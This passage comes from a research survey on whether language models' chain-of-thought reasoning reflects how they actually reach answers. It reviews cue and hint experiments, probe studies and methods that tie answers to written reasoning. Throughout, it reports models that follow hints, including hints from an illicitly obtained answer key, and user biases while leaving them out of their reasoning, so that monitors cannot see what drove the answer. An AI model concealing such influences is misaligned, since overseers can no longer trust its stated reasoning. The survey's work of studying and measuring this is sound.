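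The opposite happened with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, where the probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option the model mentioned. The probe could read the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model's answer was wrong, the probe predicted that wrong answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct one 11.5 percent. Han and colleagues changed the model, task and type of probe between the two experiments, so they can't say which caused the reversal. Their objection also applies less to a probe at the end of the prompt, where the next word is normally the start of an explanation rather than an answer.

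A model can contain information that it does not use, or at least that no one can show it uses. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could read from a model's activations whether each column of an addition would receive a carried 1. But when Dalton replaced those activations with ones from a sum with the opposite carry, the model never gave the expected answer in 64 test pairs. The replacements may have been in the wrong place, so this does not prove that the model ignored the information.

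Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid probes in their definition of a settled answer. They calculate the model's own preference between two possible verdicts:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A δ of 2 corresponds to an 88 percent probability of yes. An answer counts as settled once the model's preference for it is at least that strong and doesn't switch before the verdict appears. This definition is more precise than a probe, but it can only be applied in hindsight, because nobody can tell at the time whether the preference will switch. The researchers could also shift δ by altering activations, but this didn't reliably change the answer the model then wrote.

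A first guess may therefore be predictive and still open to revision, as in the Python example. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a question where the first guess is usually wrong. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Reasoning at length barely helped, though nine of the ten responses that recommended driving came after it.

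Jo also used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, its answer was "walk" in five of six responses that went on to say "drive". Jo suggests that walking was the default and that extended reasoning occasionally overrode it. But the tool was at least as likely to be picking up the option under discussion, since there were few cases and its answer was "walk" even immediately before the model said "drive".

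An early answer that stays the same through the reasoning isn't necessarily a problem either. Boppana and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent. On the recall questions, this saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy, so most early answers were as good as the final ones. The danger is in cases like the car wash, where the early answer is wrong and the model goes on to defend it.

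### Where freezing the reasoning comes too late

Freezing a chain of thought can't undo an answer that was settled by the end of the prompt, or stop that answer from influencing the reasoning. Freezing the steered model's reasoning about Messi would only have preserved the claim that he plays basketball.

A reader could catch that claim by checking it, and the contradiction about limes by reading carefully. An unaltered log of the same reasoning would allow both checks. If the model settled on a correct answer early and then gave a sound argument for it, a reader could not tell from either record that the answer came first.

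The type of question shows better than the freezing rule whether the answer came first. A frozen chain for one of Kudo and colleagues' puzzles probably records how the model got its answer, because the answer wasn't readable until the model had written most of the steps. For a question the model can answer from memory, an auditor would need to examine the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The text doesn't include these activations, so the auditor would have to store them separately or rerun the same model on the same prompt.

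## Biased prompts that shape the reasoning itself

A researcher has to change the prompt rather than the reasoning to detect a cause that the reasoning leaves out, such as the user's remark in the chemistry example.

### Asking each question with and without the cue

In the usual experiment, a researcher asks a model the same question twice, once as written and once with a cue that points to a particular option, such as a user's opinion. The researcher keeps the cases in which the cue moved the answer to that option, then checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

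| Effect of adding the opinion | Questions | Reasoning mentions the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same | 72 | 30 |
| Answer changes to the user's option | 25 | 5 |
| Answer changes to another option | 3 | 1 |

The mention rate uses only the middle row, which gives 5/25, or 20 percent. Counting every question would give 36 percent, but in many of the 30 mentions in the top row, the model might be considering the opinion and rejecting it. In the other 42 cases in that row, the opinion didn't change the answer, so there was no change to disclose.

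Some switches aren't caused by the cue. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that models changed 1 to 5 percent of their answers because of randomness or sensitivity to wording, so they chose cues with a larger effect, typically 10 to 30 percent for reasoning models. If 3 percent of answers in the example changed at random, spread evenly over three other options, about one of the 25 switches would be random.

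Chua and Evans used another model to judge the reasoning, and told it to be strict. The reasoning had to indicate that the cue had changed the answer, not just repeat the cue.

This test can also cover questions where truncating the reasoning is uninformative. In the discussion under *Inference-Time-Compute*, an earlier version of the study, one of the researchers points out that a model can add 10 and 10 without writing anything. Cutting its reasoning short could therefore never show that the reasoning was faithful. A cue test works on any question where the cue changes the answer.

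### Reasoning models mention cues more often

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues to prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The cues included the user's opinion about the answer and worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern, and they systematically shifted the models' answers. According to Chua and Evans, models of that period, such as GPT-3.5, justified the new answers without mentioning the cues.

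Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with ordinary chat models, which also reasoned step by step before answering. The table gives the percentage of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledged the cue's effect.

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square that marks correct options in earlier examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
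| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer planted as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

One question asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The professor favored the Hohokam, but the correct answer was the Mississippian culture. QwQ sometimes wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. At other times it credited the Hohokam with the mounds and didn't mention the professor.

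Chua and Evans tested whether reasoning models score well only because they write more and mention everything. They used a score that also penalizes mentions of cues that had no effect, and the reasoning models still did better. But no model did well when the cue was a user asking, "Are you sure?"

Training may explain part of the difference. Developers have usually trained ordinary chat models with a reward model, which scores the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o act as a reward model, it gave higher scores to responses that didn't mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that developers actually used.

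Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported lower rates of acknowledging hints for reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25 percent of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

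### How much depends on the judge and the cue

Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six categories of hint. The table leaves out one category, reordering the options, because it produced only 186 switches. The acknowledgment counts for individual hints are calculated from Young's percentages and add up to the published total.

| Hint | Runs | Switched to hinted answer | Acknowledged the hint | Mention rate (%) |
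|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 5,976 | 650 | 231 | 35.5 |
| A professor's opinion | 5,976 | 2,034 | 1,096 | 53.9 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 5,976 | 1,531 | 1,070 | 69.9 |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 5,976 | 2,829 | 2,198 | 77.7 |
| An answer from unauthorized access to the key | 5,976 | 3,232 | 2,566 | 79.4 |
| All five | 29,880 | 10,276 | 7,161 | 69.7 |

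Models disclosed hints about cheating more often than hints that appealed to authority or consistency. Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag ethical violations, but that admitting deference conflicts with training to reason independently. Disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to model size.

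DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judge probably accepted a wider range of acknowledgments.

The choice of judge makes a large difference even on identical text, so a mention rate means little without the judge's definition of a mention. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It put the overall rate at 82.6 percent and the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3 percent, presumably because a passing reference to the professor was enough to count. Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth, although Young writes that the relative rankings were stable across the two methods.

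Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final responses. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final responses. Young calls this suppression, though a final response may be too brief to repeat the point. Either way, someone who wants a record of influences should keep the reasoning as well as the explanation shown to the user.

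The way a cue reaches the model also matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model had information about the user's politics, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had looked it up. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

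Gema and colleagues counted only reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Their main measure is the share of all answers that follow the preference without such a statement:

unstated adoption = share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the preference and the model states that decision in 40 percent of them, its rate of unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. For all 15 models, this rate was 0.03 to 0.21 higher when the preference came from a tool than when identical text came from the user. Models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

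Each question had only two sides, so some answers probably matched the user's preference by chance, with no influence to disclose in their reasoning. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue. Chance matches could still explain part of the gap if models ignore tool results more often.

Instructing models to attribute all relevant information to its source had mixed results. The instruction narrowed the gap between tools and users in seven models, but in four of them the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often adopted preferences in the user's message without saying so.

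The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Luna estimate, from the prompt and the answer, how far the model had tailored its response. Adding the reasoning raised the AUC of its estimates by 0.010 to 0.019 for preferences in the user's message, but produced no detectable improvement for preferences from tools. The reasoning therefore added little to what this monitor could infer from the rest of the transcript. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more.

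### Why a biased argument can pass the earlier tests

Suppose that in the chemistry example the model writes one of two arguments, for sand or for rusting, and that its answer depends only on which one it wrote. It answers B 95 percent of the time after the argument for sand and 5 percent of the time after the argument for rusting. Without the user's remark, it writes the argument for sand 10 percent of the time. With the remark, it does so 80 percent of the time. The probability of B is

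p(B) = p(sand argument) × 0.95 + p(rusting argument) × 0.05

The probability of B is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14 without the remark and 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77 with it. The remark makes B more than five times as likely, even though it does not directly affect the answering step.

The argument for sand would do well on a corruption test, because replacing it with the argument for rusting would nearly always change the answer. It could also do well on early answering if the model didn't favor B until it had written most of the argument. Passing these tests therefore doesn't rule out rationalization. Freezing the argument wouldn't rule it out either, because the remark has its whole effect before the freeze.

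Zaman and Srivastava found cases of this kind. They took chains of thought that had switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent for one small model with the black-square hint. An answer key in the metadata mostly affected the answer directly, while the black squares mostly affected it through the reasoning.

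In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reasoning still leads the model to the hinted answer after the hint is removed. They chose 40 exam questions on which the hint, a professor's opinion, made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They pasted its first sentence after a prompt with no hint and let the model finish 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

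The more of the biased chain the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and think the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in hinted chains, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to backtrack.

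Any argument for a wrong answer should push a model toward that answer, even if the argument was written without a hint. The pasted chains therefore show that the text was enough to bias the model's answer, but not that the hint influenced every sentence. The drop in how often "Wait" appears is better evidence that the hint influenced the writing, because it comes from comparing chains written with and without hints.

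Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more realistic task. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using résumés that were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity in their reasoning, but the names affected which observations Qwen3-8B made. Across eight résumés, the differences in these observations accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men. This estimate comes from a regression that was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with pasted reasoning.

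### Opposite questions with the same answer

Planted hints are artificial, and models might handle ordinary questions more openly. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* therefore uses 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions about places, films, books and similar subjects, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" One answer must be yes and the other no. The researchers sampled ten responses to each question from 15 widely used models and one that had only been pretrained.

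A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that type of question leaned toward yes or no by at least 5 percent, and the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often went against that leaning.

One pair of questions was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 attempts. One of those responses included the argument that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. The model was therefore right 99 percent of the time on the first question and at most 37 percent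 of the time on the second.

The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking had two such pairs, or 0.04 percent. The conditions are strict, so milder cases don't count. When the researchers took more samples from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76 percent of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

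The researchers call the pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization, meaning that the model leans toward yes or no and then finds reasons for that answer. They also consider another explanation, that the wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then determine the answer. A model that gives the same film two different release dates may have recalled a different date each time.

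Simple variation in recall is unlikely to explain the errors fully. The researchers note that the errors are systematic, and that models sometimes keep the same facts for one version of a question but alter them for the other. They also found that probes could partly predict the bias before the reasoning began. But wording could also influence recall in a systematic way, and the researchers say they haven't established whether the answer or the reasons came first.

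The distinction matters less to someone reading a frozen chain. In either case, the order of the names in the question helped determine the answer, and the reader can't tell this from the text. To detect it, the reader would also have to see the reasoning for the reversed question.

### Initial beliefs as a source of bias

A model's own first impression can bias its reasoning in much the same way as a cue. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compare this to the human tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. They add a belief B to the two-part formula for reasoning R and answer A, given question Q:

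P(A, R | Q, B) = P(A | Q, R, B) × P(R | Q, B)

The belief B can affect both how the model writes the reasoning and how it uses it. The question and the model together determine B, so it isn't really a separate input. The formula therefore describes the same process as before, with B as a label for one of the influences on it.

Wan and colleagues had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions without reasoning, and estimated each model's belief from the probabilities it gave the options. They treated a belief as stronger when the probability was more concentrated on one option. In their main case, Mistral-7B on commonsense questions, stronger beliefs were associated with shorter reasoning that explained the favored answer more and the rejected ones less. The reasoning was also more likely to end up supporting the model's first choice.

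They then separated errors in writing the reasoning from errors in following it by having four other language models read each chain and vote on which answer it supported. As Mistral-7B's initial belief became more confidently wrong, its final accuracy fell steadily, but it followed its own reasoning about as well as before. Most of the additional errors therefore arose while it was writing the reasoning.

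These are correlations, and some have benign explanations. For example, explanations may be shorter when the model can already answer the question. But the separation of errors fits the calculation for the sand argument, in which the answer follows the text the model writes and the bias is in that text.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to detect a hint's influence from a model's activations. They sorted responses to hinted questions into three main groups. In the chemistry example, a response is "motivated" if the model answers C without the remark and B with it, "resistant" if it answers C both times, and "aligned" if it answers B both times. Someone who sees only the frozen argument for sand can't tell whether the response is motivated or aligned, since both end in B.

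Probes were trained on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using only chains that didn't mention the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated responses from the other two groups with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. In the harder comparison, between motivated and aligned responses, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano after it had read the prompt, the full chain and the answer. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

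Mirtaheri and Belkin describe motivated reasoning as justifying a predetermined answer, but the early probes don't establish that the answer was predetermined. A probe might detect that the model is unsure about the question and so likely to be swayed, even if that happens only during the reasoning. GPT-5-nano is also a small model, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

In one case, researchers measured how accurately a probe could identify the hinted option as Qwen3-8B reasoned about exam questions. At one layer, its accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25 percent in the middle, and 95 percent near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But in their tests at the end of the reasoning, probes could identify the hinted option even when the model had chosen a different one, so detecting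 the hint doesn't show that the model used it.

### Whether leaving out the cue makes the reasoning false

Zaman and Srivastava reply to such results that an account can be incomplete without being false. They argue that a cue test measures whether a model reports one known influence, which is a narrower question than whether its reasoning matches its computation. The results on nudged reasoning partly support them. If a hint slightly shifts many choices in the reasoning and the answer follows from those choices, the text may accurately record most of what happened. Macar and colleagues also regard such chains as genuine but biased reasoning, and note that hints usually do not change a model's answer.

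The reply works best when everything in the text is true and the cue only tipped a close decision. It works less well for QwQ's claim that the Hohokam built the temple mounds, or for reasoning that gives a film different release dates depending on the question. Mentioning the professor would make QwQ's account more complete, but the claim about the mounds would still be false.

An account with no false statements can still mislead readers about how the model would have answered a different prompt. A reader of the argument for sand would expect the model to answer B whether or not the user had expressed an opinion. Rerunning the question without the user's remark would show that this is wrong, and doing so requires only an ordinary log that includes the prompt. Knowing what to remove is harder. In the résumé experiment, the researchers already suspected the names, but someone auditing a single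 decision would have to guess which detail of the prompt had mattered.

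## Making the answer depend on the written reasoning alone

If the answering step has access to the question, a model can answer without using its written reasoning. Researchers have tried to limit or prevent this by splitting up the question, hiding it from the answering step, or having a program compute the answer from the written steps.

### Answering the parts of a question separately

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a method called factored decomposition on a chat model with the same base as Claude 1.3. One of the test questions was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

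1. Decomposition. The model reads the question and writes simpler subquestions, here when each band formed.
2. Subquestion answering. The model answers each subquestion in a fresh context that doesn't contain the original question. It answers 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. If a later subquestion needs an earlier answer, the model inserts that answer and repeats the process.
3. Recomposition. The model sees the original question again, along with the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an option.

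A user's remark in the original prompt can't reach the second stage unless the model copies it into a subquestion. In the chemistry example, a model asked only whether settling sand becomes a new substance has no user opinion to defer to, and would presumably answer no.

The researchers also tested a version in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the effect comes from the format and how much from the isolation. The table gives averages over 1,200 questions from four tasks.

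| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to truncation (0–100) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biasing cue (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

With worked examples but no reasoning, the model was right 79.7 percent of the time. Ordinary chain of thought added 6.3 points and factored decomposition added only 2.1, so isolating the subquestions removed about two-thirds of the benefit of reasoning. Some of the loss probably came from subquestions that made no sense out of context, which the model sometimes asked again without fixing them.

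The last row averages the results for two very different cues. Making (A) the correct option in every worked example hardly affected any of the three methods. Having the user suggest a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with ordinary chain of thought, 29.1 points with subquestions in one context, and 9.2 points with factored decomposition. The researchers found no reasoning that mentioned either cue.

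Writing subquestions in one context made the answer three times as sensitive to mistakes in the reasoning, but it also made the model more likely to be swayed by the user. Answering subquestions in separate contexts, not the question-and-answer format, reduced the user's influence.

The remaining 9.2-point drop could have arisen at the first or last step. The model sees the whole prompt when it chooses the subquestions, so it might ask only about the option the user prefers. It also sees the question again at recomposition, where it can ignore the subanswers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected this second effect to be limited but did not measure it separately. Factored decomposition therefore reduces the prompt's direct influence on the answer but does not eliminate it.

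### Taking the question away

Viteri and colleagues remove the question from the answering step, as Camburu and colleagues did, but they use one language model for both reasoning and answering instead of a separate labeling network. The model reads the question q and writes reasoning r of limited length. It then predicts the answer a from a context that contains r but not q. The method is called Markovian because, as in a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the written reasoning.

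An ordinary model does badly at this because its reasoning leaves out details that the answering step needs. The researchers therefore train it with the reward

R = ln π(a | r) − ln π′(a | r′)

Here a is the correct answer, π is the model in training and r is its reasoning. The second term uses π′, a frozen copy of the original model, and r′, the reasoning that this copy wrote for the same question. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives it 0.2, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Subtracting the frozen copy's score keeps the reward small for questions that the original model could already answer easily.

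Training aims to maximize the average of R. The model writes several chains of thought for each question, and training makes the better ones more likely and improves the model's ability to answer from a given chain. A penalty discourages the model from writing very differently from how it wrote before training.

Before training, when Llama 3.1 8B had to add 15 numbers, it listed them and gave a wrong total. After training, it wrote out a running total, starting with 1 + 47 = 48 and 48 + 35 = 83. The table compares this training with an otherwise identical version in which the answering step had access to the question.

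| Task | Token limit for reasoning | Untrained (%) | Trained, question visible (%) | Trained, question removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 100 | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 150 | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 50 | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 50 | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 150 | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |

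Removing the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but nearly all of the loss was on GSM8K and MMLU. The differences on the other three tasks were within the margin of error. The loss may have been largest on MMLU because the reasoning had to include both an argument and enough of the question and its options for the answering step to choose among them. The training recipe also mattered, since a variant that skipped one step in scaling the rewards reached 62.8 percent on MMLU. The method doesn't always work. Qwen3 4B improved from 13.0 to 71.6 percent on GSM8K but got almost none of the long sums right even after training.

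Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning by deleting, cutting or scrambling parts of it. The model that couldn't see the question lost more accuracy than the one that could, by 25.0 points on ARC Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. This result was close to guaranteed, because a model that can see the question can start again when its reasoning is damaged, while a model that can't has nothing else to use. The experiment confirms that a model without the question can't bypass the written reasoning, which the design already ensured, but it provides little evidence about the quality of that reasoning. On the long sums, the model that could see the question was slightly more sensitive, by 1.5 points, probably because neither model could redo 15 additions without writing out the steps.

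In another test, Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's reasoning about GSM8K problems to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. As Llama's training went on, its reasoning also made the correct answers more probable for the other models. They take this as evidence that the text carries its information in ordinary language rather than in a code that only the trained model can read. It is weaker evidence that the other models used the reasoning steps, because GPT-2 could have done well by copying an answer stated in the text. In the paper's sample chains, the reasoning about a sum includes "The answer is 761", and the reasoning about a GSM8K problem ends by stating that one frog weighs 108 pounds more than another.

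Unlike an ordinary model, this design lets an auditor who has the stored reasoning and the model rerun the answering step and check that the text alone leads to the recorded answer.

Other pressures on training push in the opposite direction. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, also recognize the direct path but leave it open, treating the prompt as permanently available. They reward reasoning for adding what the prompt lacks and charge it for everything else:

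maximize I(r; a | q) − β I(q; r)

The first term measures how much the reasoning adds to what the question already reveals about the answer. The second measures the information the reasoning shares with the question, and β sets how heavily that counts. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, this objective shortened the reasoning by about 24 percent and raised average accuracy by 1.5 points. But reasoning that saves tokens by not repeating the question is harder to use without the question, so a developer who wants reasoning that stands on its own would train for different text than one who wants it short.

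### Hiding the question from the answer only

Deleting the question also discards the internal states the model built while reasoning with access to it. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps those states. The model writes its reasoning normally. When the answer begins, *CASE* sets the model's attention to the question's tokens to zero in every layer but leaves the multiple-choice options visible.

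Before that, they fine-tune the model on four kinds of example:

- ordinary questions with correct reasoning and answers;
- the same questions with reasoning that leads to a different answer, which the model must then give;
- questions with a false cue, such as an MIT professor's opinion, but with the original reasoning and answer;
- examples with the question left blank.

The last three kinds train only the answer so that the model doesn't learn to write the altered reasoning. The table shows what each part of the method contributed for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC Challenge.

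| Measure (%) | Original model | Fine-tuning only | Masking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.2 | 88.8 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| Answer changes when dots replace the reasoning | 13.6 | 14.0 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Answer changes when the question changes but the reasoning doesn't | 32.4 | 18.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

Masking produced most of the increase in the answer's dependence on the reasoning. It also lowered accuracy by about two points, which the fine-tuning recovered. Average accuracy across three models and four datasets was 74.9 percent, about the same as that of the strongest competing method in each case. Hiding the question in this way therefore seems to reduce accuracy much less than Markovian training did on MMLU, although the tasks, models and visible options differ.

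Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the question after the same fine-tuning. Accuracy on ARC Challenge was 85.6 percent, slightly lower than with masking. Changing the question still changed 18.0 percent of the answers, against 0.8 percent with masking, which is surprising because a deleted question shouldn't affect the answering step. Random sampling or changes to the options might explain some of these cases. I don't think the comparison shows that masking blocks the direct path from question to answer better than deletion does.

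It blocks the direct path from question to answer less completely, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the model's internal states during the reasoning still contain information about the question.

Their results on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer, suggest that this leakage can be large. When they masked the whole question, replaced it with a different one and kept the text of the reasoning, 65.0 percent of the answers changed. If the answering step had used only that text, chance could have changed at most about half of them. The new question was therefore very probably still affecting the answer, presumably through the states the model computed as it reread the old reasoning. The researchers instead say the figure is high because a model can't reliably answer "true" or "false" when it can't see the statement it is judging. In practice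 they mask only 80 percent of the question on such tasks, which gave an accuracy of 76.6 percent, compared with 71.4 percent when they masked all of it.

This difference between the two methods matters to someone checking a frozen record, because a Markovian answering step uses only the text of the reasoning, while a masked one uses more than that text.

An earlier method lets the model see the question and relies on training. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) first gave models reasoning that belonged to a slightly different question. When the question was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, the substituted reasoning explained how Poseidon resembles Neptune. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30 percent of the time when given altered reasoning.

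The proposed remedy, FRODO, uses two small models. The first writes the reasoning and is trained to prefer correct chains to misleading or irrelevant ones. The second answers using the question and that reasoning. Its training rewards the right answer after correct reasoning and the corresponding wrong answer after altered reasoning. It also widens the gap between how strongly the correct and altered chains support the right answer. Rewarding wrong answers will seem odd to anyone who thinks a model should answer correctly even after bad reasoning.

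FRODO modestly increased the answer's dependence on the written reasoning. Altering the reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on StrategyQA by 39.9 points after FRODO training, compared with 32.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning. On a second task, the drops were 31.2 and 29.2 points. FRODO improved accuracy more clearly, but Wang and colleagues found that its effect on the direct path from question to answer varied by model. When they changed ARC Challenge questions but kept the reasoning, FRODO built on Llama 3.1 8B changed 8.6 percent of its answers. FRODO built on Qwen3-8B changed 46.6 percent, more than the 38.2 percent for Qwen3-8B without FRODO.

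### Letting a program compute the answer

The direct path disappears if a language model doesn't produce the answer. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) have a model translate the question into code, which an ordinary program then runs. For the train tickets in the earlier example, the model might write `total = 2 * 40 + 3 * 20 - 20`, and a Python interpreter would return 120. Changing the child's fare in the code from 20 to 30 must change the result to 150, so no corruption test is needed to show that the answer depends on the code.

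The method uses Python for mathematics, a logic language for some factual questions, a planning language for a kitchen robot's tasks, and a small set of rules for family relationships. With Codex, a model for writing code, it was more accurate than ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. The relative gains ranged from 3.4 percent on planning to 21.4 percent on family relationships. Removing the question improved accuracy on these tasks, probably in part because an interpreter doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. But the researchers chose tasks that they could express in a formal language, and many questions that people ask a chatbot can't be expressed that way.

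The guarantee covers only the code. The model also writes comments in English that break the problem into subquestions, and nothing in the main experiments ensured that the comments matched the code. A reader who can't program would have to rely on the comments, which have no effect on the answer.

The guarantee also covers only what happens after the model writes the code. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes down the two densities and the program compares them. If a user's opinion led the model to write a density for the pear that was higher than water's, the program would compare the numbers correctly and return the wrong answer. Lyu and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the translation into code is interpretable. The model could also write `total = 120` instead of code that calculates the total.

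Later systems have much the same weak point. *Logic-LM* (2023) passes the translated problem to a logic solver, and describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition seems misplaced to me, because the solver's answer follows exactly from the formulation even when the formulation doesn't match the question. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) also has a solver do the inference. To decide whether a statement is true, the solver checks whether the translated facts are consistent with the statement and, separately, with its negation. Translation errors remain common enough to matter, so the method can also relax some of the constraints and look for where the chain of reasoning breaks.

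*VeryTrace* (2026) translates an existing chain of thought into a formal language whose syntax software can check. Another language model then scores from 1 to 10 how closely the translation matches the original, regardless of whether the original was logical. This can help find faulty steps in ordinary reasoning, but the result depends on how well the second model judges the translation, and the formal version didn't produce the answer.

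### Rewarding reasoning that tells the reader more

Hiding the question is awkward for tasks like programming, where the model needs to consult the instructions as it writes its output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, leave the prompt visible and train the reasoning to carry more information about the output. For each prompt, they sample several chains of thought with their outputs. The reward for chain i, which led to output oᵢ, is

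Rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | q, rᵢ) − log p̄(oᵢ)]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens and p̄(oᵢ) is the average probability of that output across all the sampled chains. Suppose there are four chains and a one-token answer that has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer has probability 0.9 after every chain, the reward is zero. A settled answer thus earns nothing, however good the argument for it looks.

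A second term limits how much training can change the output that follows any given chain, so the improvement has to come mainly from the reasoning the model writes.

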